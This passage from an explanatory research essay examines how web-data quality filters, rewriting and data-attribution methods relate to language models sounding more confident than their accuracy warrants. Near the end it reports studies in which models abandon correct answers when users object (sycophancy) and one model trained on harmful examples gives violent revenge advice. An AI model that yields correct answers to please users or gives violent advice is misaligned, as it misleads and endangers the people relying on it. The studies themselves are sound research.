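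The classifier behind DCLM, an open collection from 2024, works in much the same way but uses very different reference texts. Its examples of good text are answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people explain things simply, and conversations from OpenHermes 2.5, mostly written by GPT-4. A web page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question.

The other method uses grades. For FineWeb-Edu, another open collection, Llama 3 70B graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller student model, with 110 million parameters, learned to predict those grades and then scored the whole collection, because running the larger model on every page would have cost far too much. The usual cutoff for keeping a page is 3. The student model can read only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words.

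Neither method involves checking a page's claims against a source. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a formula for what the reference-set method measures. If the classifier sees equal numbers of good and bad examples and learns perfectly, a page's score is

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the page's probability in the reference set and p_web its probability in ordinary web text. With invented numbers for three kinds of page, the scores would be:

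| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy explainer | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Forum discussion | 45% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Advertisement or product page | 5% | 75% | 0.06 |

This classifier would be very good at removing advertisements. But a correct page about grainy honey is a tidy explainer, and so is the page that wrongly attributes the graininess to cane sugar. Both would score about 0.83 unless the false claims affected the wording in a way the classifier could detect. For a model that works from words and short phrases, "pure honey stays liquid" and "pure honey never stays liquid" are almost the same input.

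Training a classifier on a large model's grades could select for truth better, because the large model may give lower grades to pages that contradict facts it has learned. But it grades educational value rather than accuracy, and a classifier with 110 million parameters probably can't reproduce much of its factual knowledge.

### GPT-3's filter and unreliable news

In an older study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether a filter favours accurate text. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's published description and used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

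A result that narrowly misses significance doesn't rule out a real difference, but with this many articles the difference can't be large. If the test used all of them, the p-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing the filter differed by no more than about 2 percentage points at any cutoff.

The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, so the test may understate the filter's ability to detect false ones. Still, many articles from unreliable outlets got high scores, presumably because those outlets write in the style of ordinary news.

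Style and subject matter had clearer effects. In 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 points lower out of 100, after adjusting for topic and length. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points, and writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election instead of food added 35. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the exam question than on how well the student had answered it.

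The pronoun penalty suggests that the filter would mark down "I think", though the researchers didn't test hedges. In the honey example, the penalty would lower the score of the correct forum reply but not that of the explainer, which never uses "I" or "you". But it would also apply to "I'm certain" and to how-to pages that address the reader as "you", as many content-farm pages do. It wouldn't apply to "perhaps" or "probably". So this is weak evidence that the filter removed hedges in particular, and a 5-point penalty is small compared with the effect of topic.

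### The same page in the style of Wikipedia

Newer classifiers respond to style too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. A language model rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project then scored both versions.

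| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or lower at first and passed the cutoff of 3 after rewriting. FineWeb-Edu's figure is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its main text. With a stricter cutoff of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let in about 1%. In a separate test of that classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

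This is good evidence that style affects the score, since the facts were supposed to stay the same. It isn't conclusive, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies, and a better-organised page may also be more educational and so deserve a higher grade. Most pages that failed in their original form failed again after rewriting, so style seems able to lift a borderline page over the cutoff, but not a page with little educational content, such as a shopping page.

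The researchers also checked whether the large model's grades were too generous. Three students graded each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller.

A better test of whether these classifiers select for truth would be the opposite experiment, which would add false claims to well-written pages and check whether their scores fall. It would be easy to run because the classifiers are public.

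### Filters change the mix of pages

Filters also change which kinds of page end up in a model's training data. Wettig and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to their collection of web pages and kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion of 200 billion tokens.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
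| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Before filtering, the three explanatory formats at the top of the table are about as common as comment sections and question-and-answer forums combined. After FineWeb-Edu's filter, they are more than four times as common, at 24.7% against 5.6%. After DCLM's filter, the two groups are still about equally common, at about 15% each, probably because the filter's reference set includes Reddit answers.

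The choice of filter could unintentionally halve how often a model sees hedges. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that 40% of claims in forums and 5% of claims in explainers contain a hedge. If each format's share of the claims matches its share of the text, about 21% of the claims in these formats contain a hedge before filtering, compared with 22% after DCLM's filter and 11% after FineWeb-Edu's.

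FineWeb-Edu's filter does not necessarily make models overconfident. If the knowledge articles it favours are more accurate than the comments it drops, their unhedged statements are more often justified. The filter also raises the share of health pages from 6.5% to 14.3%, which could be good or bad depending on whether the extra pages come from hospitals or content farms.

Wettig's team also tested how much of the filters' benefit came from this change in the mix. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on pages chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered text. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine benchmarks, so most of that filter's benefit seems to come from favoring certain kinds of page rather than picking the better pages within each kind. It reproduced only 35% of DCLM's gain, so DCLM's classifier must be detecting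 something else about individual pages. The team mentions misspellings and factual errors as possibilities, but didn't test either.

### The case for filtering

Filters do raise benchmark scores. In the same experiments, average accuracy was 51.6% without a classifier, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1% with DCLM's. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used a different filter to select text for Gemma 3 models trained from scratch, and that filter significantly outperformed random selection on eight common tasks.

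These gains seem to be limited, indirect evidence that the filters select for accuracy. Several of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, such as school science, and a filter that let in much more false text would be unlikely to improve the answers. But a model could improve just by reading more about science and fewer product descriptions, and the 84% result suggests that this is much of what happened with FineWeb-Edu. The questions also tend to cover well-established facts, which even a careless explainer probably gets right.

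Nait Saada's team also gives the best account of why filtering works. They filtered web text with several reference sets, trained 350-million-parameter models on the results, and tested them on school science questions. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy. But with some reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. If filtering worked by finding pages like the reference set, those models should have predicted it better.

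The scoring formula explains this result because it favours pages that resemble the reference set and differ from typical web text. In a further test, the team built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on web pages filtered to match it. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering mainly removes bad text, and that the quality it measures is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

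Quality classifiers are useful against spam, broken pages and advertising, which look different from reference text, but less useful against content farms, whose explainers can look much like reference text.

The benefits may also depend on how much compute a developer has and on the starting text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with a large enough model and enough training steps, unfiltered web text gave a lower average loss than any of its filtered versions. The largest model tested had only a billion parameters. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) applied a DCLM-style classifier to ClimbMix, which NVIDIA had already curated. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the text the classifier selected scored 0.247 on 22 tasks, compared with 0.261 for one trained on a random selection.

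### Can a filter score accuracy itself?

Some recent projects have tried to measure accuracy directly. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), Garrod, Ince and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of excerpts on six criteria, including factual accuracy. A smaller model then learned to score each text on every criterion, with the text GPT-4.1-mini preferred scoring higher. On new pairs, it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91.7% of the time, averaged over the six criteria. That figure doesn't measure how often the accuracy judgments were correct, and GPT-4.1-mini had only the excerpts and its own knowledge to judge by.

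The team then scored 322 million pages from FineWeb-Edu and kept the roughly 16% that were above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. A model trained on a mixture that included these pages averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for one trained with ordinary FineWeb-Edu pages. The researchers had also mistakenly produced a version with a looser cutoff for accuracy and a stricter one for teaching structure, which averaged 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the second version may have scored higher by chance. But these results give no evidence that the accuracy score caused the gain.

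An accuracy score can also depend on genre. When Garrod and colleagues scored preschool materials for accuracy, the scores fell into two clusters, perhaps because fairy tales aren't factually accurate. Their criterion rewards an absence of unsupported claims, which could favour a writer who hedges a doubtful claim, but it also rewards precision, which could favour one who doesn't.

*AutoData* instead counted errors. It used Gemini 3 Flash to read about 4.5 million ClimbMix documents and list the factual claims that the model was confident were wrong. The model listed an average of 0.35 claims per document, and none in 72% of documents.

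So about 28% of these documents contained at least one apparent error, whereas the audit in the previous section found errors in only 2.6% of checkable documents. The two studies used different collections and judges, but the instructions probably matter most, since a model told to list each wrong claim will find more errors than a model asked for a single verdict on the whole document. This makes the audit's low figure seem less reliable as an estimate of how many pages contain a mistake. The share of claims that are wrong could still be small. If a typical document makes 20 checkable claims, an average of 0.35 errors per document means that fewer than 2% of claims are wrong.

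Meng and colleagues then let an AI agent search for good ways to select documents. When the agent had the error counts, along with counts of reasoning steps and faulty reasoning steps, its best method had a prediction loss of 0.95021 bits per byte, compared with 0.95181 for random selection. That is an improvement of less than 0.2%, and features that take little compute, such as document length and variety of wording, did almost as well. The study didn't test the error counts alone.

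Prediction loss is also a poor measure of whether removing errors helps. The test documents came from the same collection, so roughly a quarter of them probably contain errors too. A model that had learned fewer falsehoods might be slightly worse at predicting them.

Yandex's technical report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a much larger effort to find factual text. The company first looked up web pages that helped to answer its benchmark questions and checked whether they were in its training data. Its crawl had missed 41% of them and its filters had removed another 24%, leaving 35%. The filters had therefore rejected about four in ten of the useful pages that the crawl had found.

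Yandex then had a large model label several hundred thousand documents and trained new classifiers on the labels. Smaller classifiers discarded most of the web, and one with 8 billion parameters classified the remaining 5%. Together they kept about 95% of the relevant documents. The score on a difficult factual benchmark rose from 51.2% to 56.1% with the new training data as a whole, which also included rewritten pages and other changes.

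This is probably the clearest demonstration that a filter can improve what a model knows. But these classifiers select for pages rich in useful facts, without checking whether the facts are right. The honey explainer could easily pass as a factual page because it offers a definition, a cause and some advice.

### Rewriting weak pages in an encyclopedic voice

Some developers rewrite pages as well as selecting them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz name Nemotron-CC as one project that paraphrased low-quality text in the style of Wikipedia to improve it. The project did this after filtering, without explicit rules on how much the rewriting model could change.

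Rewriting could remove signs of doubt without making anything more accurate. The forum reply about honey might become "Honey crystallizes when glucose comes out of solution", which is true but no longer hedged. The explainer would be slightly neater but still false. A model can rewrite a page without checking its claims, and if it is told to preserve the information, it should keep the false ones.

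Suppose that a set of pages contains 1,000 claims, 200 hedged and 800 stated plainly, and that 60% of the hedged claims and 90% of the plain ones are right. These numbers are invented. If a rewrite removes every hedge and changes nothing else, 84% of the claims are still right, but the number of wrong claims stated plainly doubles from 80 to 160, and the text no longer shows which claims are less likely to be right.

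The best evidence of this is the rewriting study by Belem and colleagues described earlier, in which most models raised the certainty of scientific findings more often than they lowered it. Those rewrites were for a newspaper or were simple paraphrases, so the rate for encyclopedic rewriting could differ.

Yandex researchers measured how well models learn from rewritten text. In short training runs, they used encyclopedia pages they knew contained the answers to a benchmark.

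| Training text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Rewritten pages | 61.8% |
| Original and rewritten pages | 64.1% |
| Original pages, rewritten pages and questions with answers | 66.4% |

Seeing the same facts in several forms helped the model learn them. Presumably the method works just as well for false claims, so rewriting an inaccurate page in several ways could teach a model the page's mistakes more effectively than the original would. Yandex didn't test this, because its source pages contained the right answers.

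Rewriting can also produce different voices. Yandex's examples include a passage about the founding of Saint Petersburg retold once as a riverboat tour guide's talk and once as a medieval chronicle. A developer could also tell the rewriting model to keep the author's hedges, or to add one wherever a claim looked doubtful.

Yandex noticed one problem with tone in questions and answers that its search system had generated. One Russian question about crows could have meant how many eggs they lay, how long they incubate them or when they breed. The answer in the training text gave the number of eggs and the season without mentioning the ambiguity. After training, the model answered a similar question about incubation time with the number of eggs. This is a single example, but it shows how generated text can teach a model to give a definite answer where a careful person would ask what the question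 meant.

### Calibration after filtering

Almost all of these studies judged filters by benchmark accuracy or prediction loss, neither of which shows whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One exception, *The Magic Correlations* (2026), measured the correlation between models' confidence and accuracy and found that the effect of FineWeb-Edu's filter varied greatly with model size. In some cases, strict educational filtering could maintain or improve accuracy while making confidence a worse guide to it.

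This result is the most relevant in this section because it shows that a filter can look successful on benchmarks while harming calibration. *The Magic Correlations* also reports that the relationship between confidence and accuracy largely persisted through later training on example answers. If that holds for other models, choices about pretraining text could affect a finished assistant, as the fourth link in the case against content farms requires.

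The study concerns the model's internal confidence, not its wording. The filter changes the topics, formats and style of the training text together, so the harm to calibration can't be attributed specifically to confident explainers.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that as models trained on synthetic data, their calibration got worse before their accuracy did. Web pages that a model has rewritten are partly synthetic, so training on them might have the same effect, and a developer who watched only benchmark scores would notice it late.

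## Whether stated confidence can be traced to training documents

Data attribution starts with text a model has written and estimates which training documents made the model more likely to write it. Filtering studies work in the other direction, starting with the training data and measuring its effect on the model. With a reliable attribution method, researchers could take an overconfident answer and check whether content-farm explainers contributed to it.

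Nobody seems to have traced models' stated confidence to content-farm explainers. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) comes closest, tracing the probabilities that models state for their own answers back to training data. Its result is only as reliable as the attribution methods it uses, which have serious weaknesses.

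### Training again without a document

The most direct method is to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. This measures the document's causal effect, but it takes a great deal of computation. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models because the starting values and document order are random, so researchers have to repeat each comparison many times. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that removed each of 50 examples in turn from a set of only 1,024. It took 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model, 51 for each of 50 random seeds.

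Tone is even harder to study this way, because no single page has much effect on it. Suppose a model is trained on 900 claims from explainers and 100 from forums, and copies the overall rate of hedging. If explainers hedge 5% of their claims and forum users 40%, as in an earlier invented example, the model will hedge 8.5% of the time. Removing one average explainer claim raises that rate by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is far too little to detect. Multiplying that effect by 900 gives about 3.15 points, but removing all 900 claims together would raise the rate by 31.5 points, to 40%.

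The effects of individual explainers add up to only a tenth of the group's effect because the explainers are redundant. If one is removed, the model still learns the same habit from hundreds of others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses this by adding a term for each pair of examples in a group. On six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates matched the results of removing whole groups much better than those of earlier influence methods.

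*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also warns that adding up the scores of individual documents doesn't give their effect as a group, and that a broad category can hide opposing effects. Content farms could be such a category if their accurate pages improved a model's calibration and their inaccurate ones harmed it.

### Comparing gradients

Gradient methods estimate a document's effect without retraining. A text's gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how quickly the loss on that text would rise if the parameter increased. Training on a document moves the parameters opposite to its gradient. This step also lowers the loss on other texts with similar gradients, which makes the model more likely to write them.

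A method called TracIn uses this fact. One training step on a document changes the loss on a model's output by roughly

−(learning rate) × (g_output · g_document)

where each g is a gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. TracIn sums this over several points in training. Some versions use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

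Influence functions add a correction for curvature:

influence = g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A single document moves the parameters less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data constrains them more there.

In an invented example, a model has two parameters. The output's gradient is (3, 4), and the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second.

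| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Influence with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 15 |
| B | (0, 5) | 20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.00 | 9 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on document A would lower the loss on the output by about 0.24. Cosine similarity and the curvature correction both rank A first, but cosine similarity ranks B well above C, while the curvature correction ranks C above B.

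Nobody can compute and invert the full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

Gradient methods could in principle detect a training document's influence on tone, since two texts on different subjects might push a model towards the same flat style. But an answer's gradient combines its subject, format and wording, so a high score for a document doesn't show which of these it affected.

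Attribution scores based on the ordinary loss can also miss a style that the model has learned well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a token's gradient under this loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The factor falls from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 99%. A model trained on millions of explainers probably assigns high probability to their plain phrasing, so those words would add little to any one explainer's score.

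### Matching text

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It uses an index that lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and rarest stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds in total.

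If an assistant wrote "Pure honey stays liquid forever", OLMoTrace might find web pages with that sentence. The match would be a good clue to the claim's origin, though Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. The tool is much less useful for tone, because text can sound confident by leaving out hedges, and a search can't match missing words. It also favours rare stretches of text, so it tends to discard the ordinary phrasing that makes up most of an authoritative tone.

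Changes in wording also break the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the match. The same problem would arise if a model paraphrased a claim from a web page.

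### How TracVC works

Xia and colleagues combined word matching with gradients in a method called TracVC. They applied it to 4,817 questions from five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

The model first gives only an answer. In response to a second prompt, it gives the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. TracVC searches the pretraining and post-training data separately, each time finding the ten documents that best match the words of the question and answer, and the ten that best match the words of the confidence prompt and the number. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange.

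Each question then gives 100 pairs of one content document and one confidence document from each kind of data. TracVC counts which document in each pair has the higher similarity and takes the ratio over all questions:

ratio = pairs where the content document scores higher / pairs where the confidence document scores higher

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Combined | Share of pairs that content documents win |
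|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The last column follows from the combined ratio if there are no ties. The differences look smaller in this form, since even the 13-billion-parameter model favours confidence documents in only 56% of pairs.

Xia and colleagues say that a ratio above 1 means a model grounds its confidence in relevant content. A ratio below 1 suggests that it may be copying how people express certainty. They conclude that models may learn to sound confident "without learning when confidence is justified". For example, for the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", confidence documents had similarities above 0.3 in OLMo-7B although they had nothing to do with Foxy Brown.

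They also compared versions of four models after successive stages of post-training. Later stages raised the ratio for some models and lowered it for others, but generally left it on the same side of 1. The researchers suggest that pretraining is more likely than post-training to determine which side of 1 the ratio falls on.

This would be useful evidence for the imitation view, but the comparison can't establish it. The study included no base models, and the earliest version of each model had already trained on example answers. Those answers could have put a model above or below 1 before the first measurement.

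### Three summaries of the same scores

The main result depends on how one summarises the similarity scores. Xia and colleagues also report which kind of document most often had the highest score for a question, and which kind had the higher average.

| Model | Ratio favours | Highest single score favours | Average score favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | Confidence | Confidence | Content |
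| OLMo2-7B | Content | Content | Content |
| OLMo-7B | Content | Confidence | Neither clearly |

The results are consistent only for OLMo2-7B. For OLMo2-13B, on which the study bases its main conclusion, content documents had a higher average score but scored lower in most of the pairs. This can happen if a few content documents score very high and many others score low.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less. That choice is reasonable, but if the model learned most of its information about a question from a few highly relevant documents, their extreme scores would be the ones that mattered.

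### What the scores respond to

As a check, the researchers recalculated the ratios with the stated number left out of the exchange. The combined figures barely changed, to 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it can also count against the method because it suggests that the stated confidence contributes very little to the scores. The ratios may mostly reflect influence on the question, the answer and the wording of the prompt.

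The search for confidence documents always uses the same prompt, so it returns the same ten documents whenever a model outputs the same number. A model that usually outputs 0.9 would have the same confidence documents for most questions. The results may therefore depend on a few pages that happen to contain words like "probability" and "correct".

TracVC also uses gradients only for the input embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token. A text affects only the rows for tokens it contains, so two texts with no tokens in common have a similarity of zero, even if their style is alike. Xia and colleagues note that these gradients also carry information from the model's later layers. That information changes how much a shared token counts, but tokens that appear in only one of the texts still add nothing to the similarity.

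Both steps therefore depend on shared words, and content-farm explainers rarely share words with the confidence prompt. The false explainer about honey contains neither "confidence" nor "probability". TracVC would probably retrieve it only as a content document, for a question about honey. If the explainer strongly influenced the model, the ratio would rise and the model would appear better grounded. So even a perfectly measured ratio, whether above or below 1, wouldn't show whether content farms are a source of overconfidence.

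The study also had models state their confidence as a number, and a model could learn from one set of documents to write "0.95" and from another to leave out "perhaps".

### The wrong index and the size of the models

To search pretraining data, Xia and colleagues used a single public index of the Dolma 1.7 collection, which they list as the pretraining data for all three OLMo models. That listing is largely wrong for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of its 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens, or 95%, were web pages from DCLM-Baseline. Academic papers, encyclopedia pages and mathematical text from Dolma made up less than 3%. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced this mixture, explains that DCLM-Baseline had led to better benchmark results than Dolma 1.7.

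Some web pages are probably in both collections, since both draw on Common Crawl. But *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that DCLM-Baseline contains only the 10% of its source pages that a quality classifier scored highest, so OLMo 2 may never have seen many of the pages that TracVC retrieved. A gradient method will still score a page the model never saw, but that score estimates how training on the page would change the model and doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does.

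The index may not quite fit OLMo-7B either. VentureBeat reported the release of Dolma 1.7 alongside a later model, OLMo 1.7-7B, but Xia and colleagues seem to have tested the original OLMo-7B.

The post-training data did match each model, and OLMo2-13B still had a ratio of 0.80 on that data. So the wrong index can't explain the whole result, but it makes the table's pretraining column unreliable for both OLMo 2 models.

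The researchers also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns. They base this on one 13-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter models, which differ from each other by 0.26. The OLMo 2 models also differ in more than size. The larger one trained on 5.6 trillion tokens in total, compared with 4.05 trillion for the smaller one, and used three times the peak learning rate and different preference data. An obvious next test would be the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which Ai2 has also released with its training data.

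### How well do these scores predict retraining?

Researchers can test an attribution method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model and comparing its actual losses with those predicted by the method. The rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses is called the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training examples. Two widely used approximations of an example's influence, TRAK and EK-FAC, predicted the results no better than chance. The paper's own method, also called MAGIC, calculates that influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training, and it scored 0.97.

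Good attribution is evidently possible, but MAGIC would be hard to apply to explainers. It becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and tutorials, knowledge articles and listicles make up about 10% of the web text described earlier. Each output also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so one model's 4,817 answers in the TracVC study would take the equivalent of roughly 14,000 to 24,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce the compute needed by estimating scores for many predictions together.

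MAGIC's language-model tests used fine-tuning, but in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on pretraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the model trained with those sentences had learned and checked whether the attribution methods could find the sentences responsible.

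For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the right pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. For facts, the figure was 35% with one training collection and 26% with another. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested, and TracVC uses a version of it. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that scaling all gradients to the same length seemed to favour very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." TracVC's cosine similarity involves the same scaling.

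Grammar was often easier to trace than facts, which is somewhat encouraging because tone is also a matter of language. But the pattern that was easiest to trace depends on a few specific words, and a plain statement has no such words, so its confident tone may be harder to trace.

Repetition makes attribution harder still. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. Both problems are likely with tone. A model could learn tone from millions of pages, and TracVC chooses its confidence documents because they resemble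 the prompt.

Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to replace the ordinary loss with one that doesn't shrink the gradients of well-predicted tokens, and to count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a separate test, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. With plain gradient comparison, accuracy on the affected facts fell by 7% with the usual scoring and 23% with the new scoring, so the new scoring was better at identifying the documents that accuracy depended on.

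Xia and colleagues didn't test TracVC's scores against the results of retraining. They recognise that individual scores are noisy, which is one reason they combine so many pairs. Averaging reduces random noise but can't remove a consistent bias towards documents that share words with the prompt.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Other researchers have begun to trace general traits, rather than single answers, to training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, then estimates which training examples strengthen it. The researchers tested this on fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. When they removed the examples with the highest estimates and retrained, the model scored lower for "evil" behaviour. Training only on those examples raised the score.

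In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The new method linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which seem much closer to the trait.

Researchers could look for a similar direction that separates plain statements from hedged ones, then score whole groups of web pages against it. But Kowal's team used small datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, and content-farm text would make up a much smaller share of pretraining data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) addresses writing style in pretraining, but with a small model trained on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. OLMo 2's pretraining text is about two million times larger.

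A language model's traits don't always come from identifiable documents. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how often OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer when a user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although the preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had flagged made little difference.

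Changing which models wrote the answers had a much larger effect. Training on pairs with preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%. The trait seems to have come from a faint difference across the whole dataset rather than from a small set of examples. If confident tone arises in the same way, ranking documents one by one would miss its source.

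Even identifying the responsible training stage can be difficult. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three model families, including OLMo 3. In all nine comparisons, models trained only on example answers scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. On a test where users challenged OLMo 3's correct answers, the score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. But Blank and colleagues studied the same stage of the same model and found that the rate more than doubled.

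The tests differed in their questions and in how hard the user pushed back. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, which may have left less room for the score to rise. Similarly, researchers studying confidence might attribute it to pretraining if they counted hedges and to post-training if they asked the model for probabilities.

### What a study of explainers would need

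An attribution study of explainers would have to search the text that its model really trained on, which for OLMo 2 means DCLM-Baseline. It would also need to separate tone from content. One way is to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in a hedge, such as "Grainy honey contains cane sugar" and "Grainy honey may contain cane sugar". The score for each page would be

effect on tone = influence on the plain version − influence on the hedged version

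Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of contrast for grammar and found it essential for some patterns. For tone, most of the influence of a page's subject should cancel out, because both versions are about honey.

The researchers should choose the pages by group instead of by shared words. They could sample content-farm explainers, encyclopedia entries and forum replies on the same subjects, check the pages' accuracy and estimate the effect of each group as a whole. They would also need to include the example answers and preference data from post-training, because these could have the same effect on tone.

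The comparison should cover both right and wrong answers. If a group of pages made the model hedge less on both equally, the model would sound surer without helping users spot its mistakes. If encyclopedia entries had the same effect as content-farm explainers, that would support the broader claim about confident web text and weaken the claim about content farms in particular.

Researchers would then need to check the scores by retraining at least a small model. *Rewriting History* (2025) suggests using influence functions to choose which documents to change for this, but notes that these functions can give high scores to documents that don't contain the relevant information. The experiment would have to remove or rewrite whole groups of pages, because deleting a few high-scoring explainers would leave millions of others with the same tone.

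## Whether models are more uncertain than they sound

A model can sound sure of a wrong answer for two reasons. It may have learned something false, possibly from inaccurate web pages, and so give the wrong answer a high probability. Or it may give the answer a low probability and state it without hedging anyway. In that case, the model has a useful estimate of how likely it is to be right, but its wording doesn't reflect it.

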